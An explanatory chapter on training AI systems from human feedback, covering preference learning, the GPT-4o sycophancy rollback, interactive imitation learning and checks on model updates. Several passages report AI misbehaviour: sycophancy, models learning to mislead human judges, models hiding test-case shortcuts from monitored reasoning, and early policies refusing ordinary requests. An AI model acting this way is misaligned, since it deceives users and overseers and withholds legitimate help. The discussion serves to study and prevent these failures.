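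Repeated DPO can outperform one-off DPO even without new human feedback. Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same initial comparisons. In the repeated version, a separate preference model trained on those comparisons labelled the new answers, and repeated DPO still performed better. The preference model was more accurate on new answers than the policy's own probabilities were. When the researchers used its predictions to train a policy once, without generating new answers, they got results comparable to repeated DPO in about 42% less training time. A team that sees a gain from iteration should therefore check whether it came from new feedback or from better use of the old feedback.

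### What people do when models supply the feedback

Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI, a method from 2022 in which a language model chooses between answers according to written principles. In 2023, Lee and colleagues found that training on a model's choices gave results comparable to training on human choices.

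Instead of comparing 10,000 pairs of replies, an employee might write a principle such as "Prefer the reply that admits when the cause of a fault is unknown", and a model would apply it to all 10,000. If she revises the principle, the model has to relabel every pair, which it can do quickly. But a badly worded principle will also affect every pair, so she still needs to compare some replies herself and check whether the model's choices match hers.

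*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI, a large developer, trains and checks its models. OpenAI trains a model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. People write the Model Spec and decide how much weight each signal gets. Before a release, experienced staff talk with the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and a small number of users try it.

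### When approval rises and quality doesn't

*Over-optimisation* is training that keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped getting better. Researchers can't detect this from the score alone, since it rises either way. Bai and colleagues looked for it by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

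A team can easily copy this test, but it detects only mistakes that the two reward models don't share. If the workers who supplied both halves of the data liked flattery, both reward models would give it high scores.

More rounds of comparisons don't help if people are answering the wrong question. Bai and colleagues had some workers choose the *more* harmful of two responses, to find ways of provoking harmful behaviour. Training then discouraged those responses but gave the policy few examples of good replies to difficult requests. The policy could score well simply by refusing. Early policies overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for example by telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on more requests for ordinary help, and planned to ask workers to choose the best response instead.

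#### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

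An extra signal can reverse a preference between two answers. Suppose a frank answer scores 2.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 1.5 and 0.9. The frank answer is 0.5 ahead on the main signal alone, but if the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.1.

OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during the trial too.

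OpenAI's first statement, quoted in a blog post by the software developer Willison, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence comes from people's impressions and the metrics look good. Because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The evidence about the release decision is much clearer, because testers had noticed a problem that did not appear in the measurements.

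#### Persuasive wrong answers

People can also approve of a bad answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge the results within a few minutes. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. After training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. A later review of the code attributed much of the effect to faults in the training set-up, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

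The employee at the software company can tell whether a reply is polite and clear, but she may not know whether reinstalling a driver will stop a crash. If she chooses between replies just by reading them, she may prefer a confident wrong instruction to an honest "we don't know yet". She could try the instructions before choosing, or wait to find out whether the customer's problem went away. Either would make each comparison slower but much more useful.

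### Shortcuts that disappear from view

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating. A model asked to fix a program might write that it will make the program recognise the test cases instead of repairing it. Punishing the model for writing that sentence may only teach it to leave the sentence out.

Google found evidence of this in a training run that had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

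| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model seemed to be cheating much less judging by its reasoning, but more judging by its solutions. In a comparable run where the feedback was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in these mentions. The penalized run was small and Google didn't use it for any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

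Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a forum post, Anthropic disclosed that while it was training Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function. The same error affected two other models before anyone noticed it. The exposure makes the models' reasoning less dependable as evidence, though it doesn't on its own show that they learned to hide anything.

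Feedback can change what a model shows without changing what it does. If training penalizes a model for mentioning a shortcut in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Similarly, if an employee always rejects draft replies that say "I haven't checked the logs", the model may learn to check the logs, or it may just stop admitting that it hasn't. The employee should compare the replies with a record of what the model actually did, and the company should keep some of these records out of training for separate audits.

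## Correcting a robot or software agent while it acts

Suppose the software company wants an agent that reproduces reported faults. The agent opens the product, clicks through the steps a customer described and records whether the crash appears. The employee could demonstrate this a few hundred times, and the developers could then use *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to copy what she did on each screen.

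Each click determines the next screen, so if the agent opens the wrong menu, it may reach a settings page that the employee never visited. It has no example to copy there, so it will probably make another mistake and move further from anything she demonstrated. A held-out test made from her demonstrations wouldn't reveal this problem, because it contains only screens that she reached.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this drift in two video games. They trained a program to steer a racing kart by copying a person's laps, but more laps didn't reduce how often the kart fell off the track. The laps were all much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. A program that played Super Mario Bros. often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert it copied always jumped well before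 reaching them.

### How fast the errors grow

An agent that errs on 1% of the steps in the expert's own demonstrations would get about one step wrong per run of a 100-step task if it recovered immediately after each mistake. If it never recovered from its first mistake, it would get an average of 37 steps wrong.

For ordinary imitation, the guarantee is that even in the worst case, the agent's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε, where *T* is the number of steps and ε is the error rate in situations the expert encounters. Here that is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The company learns nothing from this guarantee, because the penalty for each step is at most 1 and no agent could exceed 100 in total.

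*DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed instead:

1. The expert performs the task, and developers train a first policy on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The current policy performs the task and reaches situations of its own making.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. Developers add the new pairs of situation and action to all the earlier data.
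5. They train the next policy on the whole collection.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5, then keep whichever policy did best on validation.

The best of these policies is guaranteed to have an extra cost of at most *uT*ε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the lowest average error rate that a single policy could achieve on the situations met during training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. With *T* = 100 steps and ε_N = 1%, the main term equals *u*.

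| After one wrong action, the expert | *u* | Main term of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Loses one step | 1 | 1 |
| Needs five steps to get back | 5 | 5 |
| Can no longer complete any of the task | 100 | 100 |

DAgger therefore helps when the expert can recover from the agent's mistakes. Closing a wrong menu takes a click or two, but nobody can recover a customer's project that the agent has deleted, so the company should run its agent on a restorable copy of the product. Situations the agent reaches by mistake may also be harder than those in the expert's demonstrations, so a 1% error rate on the demonstrations doesn't imply 1% under DAgger.

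In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. In Mario, the best version travelled an average of 3,030 units through stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. That version let the expert make some of the moves in step 2, and the expert's share halved each round. A version in which the policy always played alone after round 1 averaged slightly less, at 2,980 units, perhaps because its early data contained so many examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

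### Who starts an intervention

In step 3 of DAgger, people name the right action without being in control of the agent. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out that this is hard in situations a person would never have got into. Many later systems use *interventions* instead, in which a person takes over, steers the agent back on course and returns control. Developers keep the correction as training data.

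Either the person or the agent can start an intervention. If the person is responsible for starting it, they have to watch all the time, and they will miss errors when their attention wanders or they have several agents to watch. If the agent is responsible for asking for help, the person can do other work, but the agent won't ask for help with failures it doesn't detect.

Hoque and colleagues measure the person's burden as

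B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of switches to human control, L is the time lost in each switch and I is the length of each intervention. Suppose a switch costs 15 steps. Ten interventions of 20 steps cost 10 × 35 = 350, while four of 50 steps cost 4 × 65 = 260, although the person supplies 200 steps of correction either way. Fewer, longer interventions are cheaper by this measure. *LazyDAgger* (2021) reports up to 79% fewer switches than an earlier method, with better task performance. The formula leaves out time spent watching, however, so it flatters any system in which the person has to decide when to step in.

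Agents can use several signals to decide when to ask:

| Signal | When the agent asks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Several policies trained on different samples disagree about the action | A mistake they all share |
| Risk | The estimated chance of finishing the task is low | Failures in unfamiliar situations, where the estimate is poor |
| Falling progress | A separate model watching the camera sees the task being undone | Damage the camera doesn't show |
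| Stalled progress | The same model sees no clear advance for a while | Short failures, since it has to wait |

ThriftyDAgger uses novelty and risk to decide when to ask a person for help. The person states what share of steps may trigger a request, and the software sets the thresholds from that. To prevent rapid switching, the robot regains control only when the risk falls below a lower threshold than the one that triggers a request. Ten people used ThriftyDAgger to supervise three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, the people performed 58% better on the concentration task and the robots performed 80% better.

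Measures of novelty and risk both depend on the policy, so developers have to recalibrate them as the policy changes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this by using a general-purpose model that estimates progress from video and a written instruction. On four simulated tasks, the best settings reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96. If the detector classified 96% of both failed and successful runs correctly, and 10 runs in 100 failed, a person would get about ten justified requests and four false alarms. A flag counts as correct even if it comes late, so Li and colleagues also measured how soon the detector flagged a failure. Some rival detectors remained competitive at flagging failures early.

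People's corrections aren't always right. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with robot control supervised simulated robots on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled. Judged against a well-trained reference, their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The score assumes ideal behaviour afterwards, so it may underrate a slow but sensible recovery. Even so, a method that treats every correction as the right answer will copy many poor ones, so *Q-OIL* uses corrections as soft guidance.

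### Praise and blame

A person can also rate the agent's actions without taking over. In *TAMER*, a method from 2009, the trainer responds to actions with positive, negative or no feedback. The software learns to predict these ratings and chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. The trainer doesn't need to be good at the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes an experiment in which an agent trained with a later version, Deep TAMER, outperformed its human trainers.

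TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same rating however well the agent has been doing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog. Online participants trained the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's moves were fixed in advance so that it behaved badly, acceptably or well in the first two episodes, depending on the group, and acceptably in the third for everyone.

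| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same first step in episode 3 |
|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | 9.8 |
| Acceptable: avoided them by a long route | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People praised a mediocre step when it improved on bad behaviour and criticised it otherwise. The difference between the last two groups wasn't statistically significant.

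MacGlashan and colleagues built *COACH* around this finding. It treats a rating as an estimate of the *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected result of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected result of following the current policy throughout. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. While the agent always chooses the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of 5. Once the agent has learned the best one, the middle action has an advantage of −5. COACH makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after blame, and silence leaves the policy unchanged.

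The difference matters when trainers praise less as the agent improves. The researchers used many quick rewards to teach a TAMER robot to stay still near a ball. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it moved forward, because that reward was smaller than the earlier total and so lowered the predicted rating for staying. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action. COACH learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed on the two that built on earlier training. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used strategies that suit COACH, so other people might see a smaller difference.

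Timing also affects what the robot learns from a rating. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, and this robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it could make 6 to 24 decisions before a rating arrived. COACH attached each rating to the action six decisions earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that a delay of just over a second worked for its task and trainers.

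The software company should store the agent's version with every rating, because people may sincerely give the same clicks a thumbs-up in round 1 and a thumbs-down in round 3.

### Robots that learn from takeovers

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined human takeovers with trial and error in a system called HIL-SERL. They first trained a classifier to recognise success from camera images, using about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples that took five minutes to collect. They then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practised, received a reward when the classifier detected success, and learned which actions led to success. A person with a 3D mouse took over when the robot got stuck or was heading for a state it couldn't recover from.

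The comparison method, HG-DAgger, also learns from takeovers, but only by copying them. Luo and colleagues gave it the same number of practice runs and a similar number of interventions.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success, copying only | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
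| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Average over all tasks | | 49.7% | 100% |

The average includes two tasks where interventions were impractical or undesirable, so HIL-SERL was compared with plain imitation on those. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt against 9.6. Most results come from 100 trials, where even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

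Corrections mattered most on the precise tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the system succeeded in 48% of memory-card trials and none of the dashboard trials. It still flipped an object in a pan every time, so trial and error was enough for that task.

The share of time under human control fell to zero during HIL-SERL training but didn't fall consistently under HG-DAgger. Success during training can be misleading because people rescue runs that would have failed. Developers should measure the finished policy with nobody intervening, as *ReF-HIL* (2026) does in its tests on five real tasks.

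### Two operators and twelve robots

In HIL-SERL, a person supervises the robot throughout training. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, treat that person's time as the scarce resource and ask how much the robots improve for each hour of it. In their system, two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets scenes and presses a key when a robot needs help. A teleoperator stays at a virtual-reality station and recovers the robot from there. Training a teleoperator can take weeks or months, so it makes sense to leave the walking and resetting to the floor operator.

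The floor operator sees many runs, learns from them where the policy tends to fail, and can set up those situations on purpose. Their key presses also train a model that predicts when a robot needs help. After each round, another model, VLAC-CUT, cuts the robots' unaided runs into segments and keeps the useful ones. Developers train the next policy on roughly equal amounts of those segments, the human recoveries and the original demonstrations.

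| Task | Success at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Human recoveries in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 45% | 80% | 201, 242 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% | 45% | 90% | 168, 134 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 55% | 95% | 352, 300 |
| Put a stir bar in a beaker and move it | 55% | 90% | no second round | 230 |

Zhai and colleagues also trained policies from the same starting points with the same human recoveries but without the robots' own segments. Those policies gained 10 to 15 percentage points per round, compared with 15 to 45 for the full system. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which would fit about 20 trials per policy, so some of the smaller differences may be due to one or two runs.

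The extra gain came from adding the robots' own good segments to the training data. The experiment included no comparison with adding whole, uncut runs or with using one operator per robot, so it doesn't show how much the cutting or the two-person arrangement helped.

On three of the tasks, successful attempts took longer in round 1. On the beaker task, the time rose from 72 seconds to 85, then fell to 67 in round 2. Zhai and colleagues attribute this pattern to the recovery data, from which the policy first learned to repair its mistakes. In round 2 it had more of its own clean runs to learn from and made fewer mistakes. A team that judged the first update by speed alone might have rejected it.

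When several agents need help from the same person, someone has to decide which to help first. *ARMADA* (2025) queues requests from several robots and assigns the earliest to the next free operator. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies the problem for agents that need clarification. If only the person can supply the answers and the agents have no other work, the best policy is to answer the most important questions first. But an agent may find the answer itself after asking, and searching takes time from its other work. At the software company, an agent that has asked which version a customer uses could search the crash log while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the version there.

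Most of the evidence here comes from robots and games, so the gains may not carry over to agents that use software. However, developers can often restore the exact screen where a software agent made a mistake and let a person correct it from there. Robots can only approximate this. ARMADA returns the robot to an earlier position while the operator puts the objects back.

### What to save from a takeover

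Suppose the company's agent gets stuck after 60 clicks, and the employee takes over and reproduces the crash in another 20. If the log keeps only her 20 clicks and marks the run as a success, training will treat her actions as the policy's own. The success rate will count the run as a success even though the agent failed, and the next policy won't learn what went wrong before she stepped in. If the log keeps only the first 60 clicks, the next policy won't learn how to recover.

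Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long interventions that finish the task, especially early in training. Even when fully recorded, these interventions make the system overestimate how good its situations are, probably because the system credits the robot's position for a success that depended on the person. They found it worked better to give short, specific corrections and let the robot explore in between.

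*Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhai and colleagues also work, recommends linking the warning signs, trigger, takeover, correction, recovery and outcome in a single record. The record should include what the policy tried to do, what any safety filter changed, what the person changed, what actually happened, the reason for the intervention, and its start and end times. It should also distinguish a stop by the policy from an emergency stop by a person or an equipment failure.

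For the company's agent, the segments could look like this. The labels for the agent's own actions are the four that HELP uses.

| What happened | Label | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the customer's steps | Progress | Copy |
| It clicks a greyed-out button ten times | Idle | Leave out |
| It opens the wrong project | Failure-inducing | Don't copy |
| It notices and goes back | Recovery | Copy |
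| The employee takes over | Human correction | Copy after review, and don't count the run as an unaided success |

Whether to discard failures depends on the training method. Zhai and colleagues leave them out because they found no reliable way to learn from them by imitation. HIL-SERL keeps them, since reinforcement learning can use a failed attempt to lower the value of the actions that led to it. It maintains one collection of demonstrations and another of the robot's experience, and draws equally from each. Human corrections go into both collections, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. With either method, the moment just before a takeover is worth keeping as an example of when to ask for help.

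People should be able to fix labels before they become training data. In *Recova* (2026), the operator can change a pending label or discard a round, and pausing to move an object by hand doesn't create a demonstration. Automatic labels need the same scrutiny. VLAC-CUT was 84% accurate at judging whether a run had ended in success. It was much better than rival models at detecting backward steps, but its average precision on those steps was only 39%.

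Before a batch goes into training, *Physical AI* calls for six checks:

1. The record is complete, with no missing frames or commands.
2. The recorded movements are physically possible and consistent with one another.
3. Each run is divided into the right events.
4. Someone has reviewed which runs count as successes and failures.
5. Near-copies don't dominate the batch.
6. Every item can be traced to its source, including the policy version and the operator.

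After training, developers should test the new policy on scenes, objects, operators and robot bodies that were not in the data. Improvement only in the situations the data came from isn't enough, and neither is a higher average success rate if safety or recovery got worse. The survey reports no experiment measuring what each check contributes. For a small team, the most useful first check is probably recording who was in control at every step, because nobody can reliably reconstruct that later.

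## Checking whether an update helped before accepting it

Feedback can make a model worse. The software company's F1 fell in round 2 even though all forty of the employee's corrections were right, and OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had done well in internal tests. Somebody therefore has to compare each new version with the old one before replacing it.

### What people can see for themselves

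Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell if their own feedback helped. Their agent moved around a small grid, where it earned points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and every step. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play one board and named a better action wherever it had gone wrong. The software then picked the policy that matched the most corrections so far from a small bank of ready-made policies.

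Four groups learned about the change in different ways:

- **Notice only:** a message announced the update, and the new policy took over automatically.
- **Same board:** the old and new policies played side by side on the board the participant had just corrected.
- **Random board:** they played side by side on a board drawn from a pool of 18.
- **Contrast board:** they played side by side on the board where their scores differed most.

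Everyone except the notice-only group could reject the update and keep the old policy. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board the person had corrected, but only 65% improved its average over all 18 boards. The other 35% brought no overall gain, even though the participants had passed a quiz on the rules and practised the game.

| | Same board | Contrast board |
|---|---|---|
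| Harmful updates: chose the policy that was better overall | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Helpful updates: chose the policy that was better on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Average rating for "helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" | 5.06 | 4.55 |

When an update did harm, the same-board group judged it less accurately than chance. This is probably because an update can improve play on the board the corrections came from while damaging play elsewhere, so these participants often saw a real improvement. Replaying a corrected case shows whether the correction took effect, but it's a poor basis for deciding whether to keep the update. People still rated it higher for showing what their feedback had done. The contrast group finished with better agents, averaging 9.77 points over the 18 boards, compared with 8.11 for the notice-only group.

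Solomon and colleagues used the game's true score to find the contrast board, but a team rarely has a true score for new cases. The software company can still get much of the benefit, because finding disagreements doesn't require labels. The developers can run both versions on a few thousand unlabelled comments and list those where the answers differ. The employee then judges a sample from the list without knowing which version gave which answer. The sample should be random because the most dramatic disagreement may not be typical. Even with the contrast board, people chose wrongly on 27% of harmful updates.

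Without a comparison, people may not notice that the model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, gave 252 people eight photo-matching tasks, each with one of two face-recognition models picked at random. The newer model was far better, finding 76% of the true matches compared with 54% for the older one, and returning about 20 candidates per search instead of 378. After every task but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous task. They were right 48.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

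They did rate the newer model as more accurate, at 34 against 18 on a scale from −100 to 100, so they had noticed better results without connecting them to a different model. But they didn't make full use of those results, recognising 63% of the true matches on the screen with the newer model and 56% with the older one. Their precision was about the same with both.

Mohanty and colleagues then let ten regular users of a site for identifying American Civil War photographs switch openly between the two models for two weeks. The users preferred the newer model for 54 photographs, the older one for 27, and both together for 19. One user found a face that the older model ranked second and the newer model missed completely. Keeping the old version available for a while lets users find such failures, which an average score hides.

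### When a better model makes the team worse

People who work with a model learn where it tends to go wrong. An update can raise its accuracy and still hurt them by moving the errors to places where they have learned to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this with *compatibility*, the share of cases the old model got right that the updated model also gets right:

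C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the old model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and its user knows which 200 it gets wrong and handles those correctly herself. The new model gets 850 right, but these include only 720 of the 800 that the old model got right, so C = 720 ÷ 800 = 0.90. At first the user still relies on the model for the same 800 cases.

| Type of case | Number | Who decides | Team right before | Team right after |
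|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 720 | Model | 720 | 720 |
| Only the old version right | 80 | Model | 80 | 0 |
| Only the new version right | 130 | User | 130 | 130 |
| Neither version right | 70 | User | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 920 |

The model's accuracy rises by 5 points, but the team's falls from 100% to 92%. The model's 130 new right answers don't help the team yet, because the user still handles those cases herself. Once she has relearned when to rely on the model, she can handle the 150 cases it now gets wrong, which brings the team back to 100% and leaves her with 50 fewer cases than before the update. How long she takes to relearn this depends on whether she finds out about the new mistakes.

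Bansal and colleagues tested the effect in a game. Crowd workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

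Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Teams did better when the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, such as *small* blue squares. When the update introduced errors on other objects, teams did worse than those that had received no update. The game's design made this effect easy to find, because Marvin's errors followed a simple visible rule and a mistake cost four times what a right answer earned. When errors follow no clear pattern, users have less to unlearn after an update.

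Ordinary retraining does not protect compatibility. For each of three tasks (predicting reoffending, loan default and death in hospital), Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second always ranked cases by risk more accurately, but its compatibility with the first ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few development rounds increase the data 25-fold, so a typical update probably breaks less. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that new errors are most likely when developers add categories. If the company splits "fault" into "crash" and "slow", it should expect to lose some answers that used to be right.

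#### A penalty for new errors

To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues add a term to the loss:

L_c = L(x, y, h₂) + λ · 1[h₁(x) = y] · L(x, y, h₂)

Here h₁ is the old model, h₂ is the new one, and L is the usual penalty for giving the right answer y a low probability on case x. The bracketed part equals 1 if the old model got the case right and 0 if it didn't. A case the old model got right therefore counts 1 + λ times in training, and every other case counts once. If λ is 1 and the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 if the old model got the case wrong and 1.02 if the old model got it right.

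Raising λ increased compatibility with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy fell faster. Two variants that trained the new model to match the old model's probabilities did worse, because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was less reliable.

This penalty treats all users alike. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a skin-cancer model's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% on faces. The paper's method gives extra weight in training to the kinds of case a user has dealt with. It improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average, measured over the whole curve. In one dataset of ten users, one gained more than 300% and three did slightly worse than without personalisation. Those users were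 students whose test answers the model predicted. They weren't taking its advice, so the experiment doesn't show that personalised updates help a team. For most small companies, a separate check on the cases each group of users cares about would be simpler than training a model for each group.

#### Language models and partial rollback

Replacing a language model with its successor can also introduce failures on tasks the old model handled. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models released between 2023 and 2025. The newer versions were better on average, but on one set of programming problems, each failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems its predecessor had solved.

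None of the signals the researchers tested predicted these failures everywhere. The new model's low confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions, while changes in the probability of the generated text helped more often with code and hard mathematics. The confidence signal was also much weaker in realistic conditions. On one multiple-choice benchmark, it ranked a new failure above another case 82% to 85% of the time when only questions the old model had got right were included. A team without the answers would have to include all the questions, which lowered the figure to between 59% and 63%.

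Sheng and Lu also tried a partial rollback, which sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This repairs some new failures but also loses some of the new model's right answers. Only one of the three examples they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a test of 164 problems, or about three problems, and they had picked the warning signal after seeing the results. A team that finds serious new errors should usually return fully to the old version until it has fixed them.

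### How a test set wears out

When two versions are tested on the same held-out cases, only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong help decide between them. Suppose that on the company's 100 test comments, the new version corrects 9 old mistakes and makes 4 new ones, a gain of 5 points. If the versions were equally good, each of those 13 comments would be like a coin toss, and the new version would get 9 or more of them right 13% of the time. In the 1,000-case example, the new model also gained 5 points, by 130 cases to 80, but a result like that would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

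A 13% chance of accepting a useless update may be acceptable for a single test. But if the company tested 20 useless updates and accepted any that did this well, it would have about a 94% chance of accepting at least one, assuming the results were independent.

Updates tested in a development loop aren't independent of earlier test results, because developers use each result to decide what to try next. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes this as a closed feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set. If a change to the word "freeze" raises the test score by luck, the developers will keep it and try more changes like it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues warned that people can overfit to a held-out set in this way even though the model never trains on it.

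Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a bad case in which the starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and built on whichever ones passed. A rule with a 10% error rate per test approved at least one worse model in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the rule indicated that the model's ability to rank cases had improved by at least 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but on average it had fallen by 0.025. Most developers would do less damage, since this one was deliberately trying to exploit the test set.

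Two precautions brought the risk back to 10%. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, not its score, and the standard of proof took into account the number of tests. The simplest version of this adjustment was too strict. In another simulation, with 800 test cases and 15 mostly good updates, it approved an average of two updates, while the best version approved 5.5.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same precautions to AI agents that propose improvements by themselves. Their test counts wins and losses on cases where the versions differ, and demands stronger evidence with each round and each accepted update. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is roughly

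Δ = √(2d × ln(2/δ) ÷ n)

where n is the number of test cases, d is the share of cases on which exactly one version is right, and δ is the error allowed for that decision. With 1,000 cases, d = 0.21 and an overall error limit of 5%, this comes to 4.6 points in round 1. By round 5, after two accepted updates, it has risen to 6.9 points. Later improvements are usually smaller than early ones, so a reused test set eventually can't confirm the improvements that remain.

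In runs of 200 rounds, up to 20.7% of the updates that other methods accepted were not real improvements. Sun and colleagues' method accepted none of these, but its final models were no better than those of the best other method, so the false acceptances evidently did little lasting damage. The strict acceptance rule is therefore most useful to a team that has to vouch for every update.

There is also good evidence that reusing a test set is often harmless. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), when researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, scores dropped, but the models that had done better on the old tests also did better on the new ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites an analysis of many machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of serious overfitting. Such public benchmarks usually have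 thousands of cases. A company that tunes its model on the same 100 comments every week is much closer to the situation Feng and colleagues simulated.

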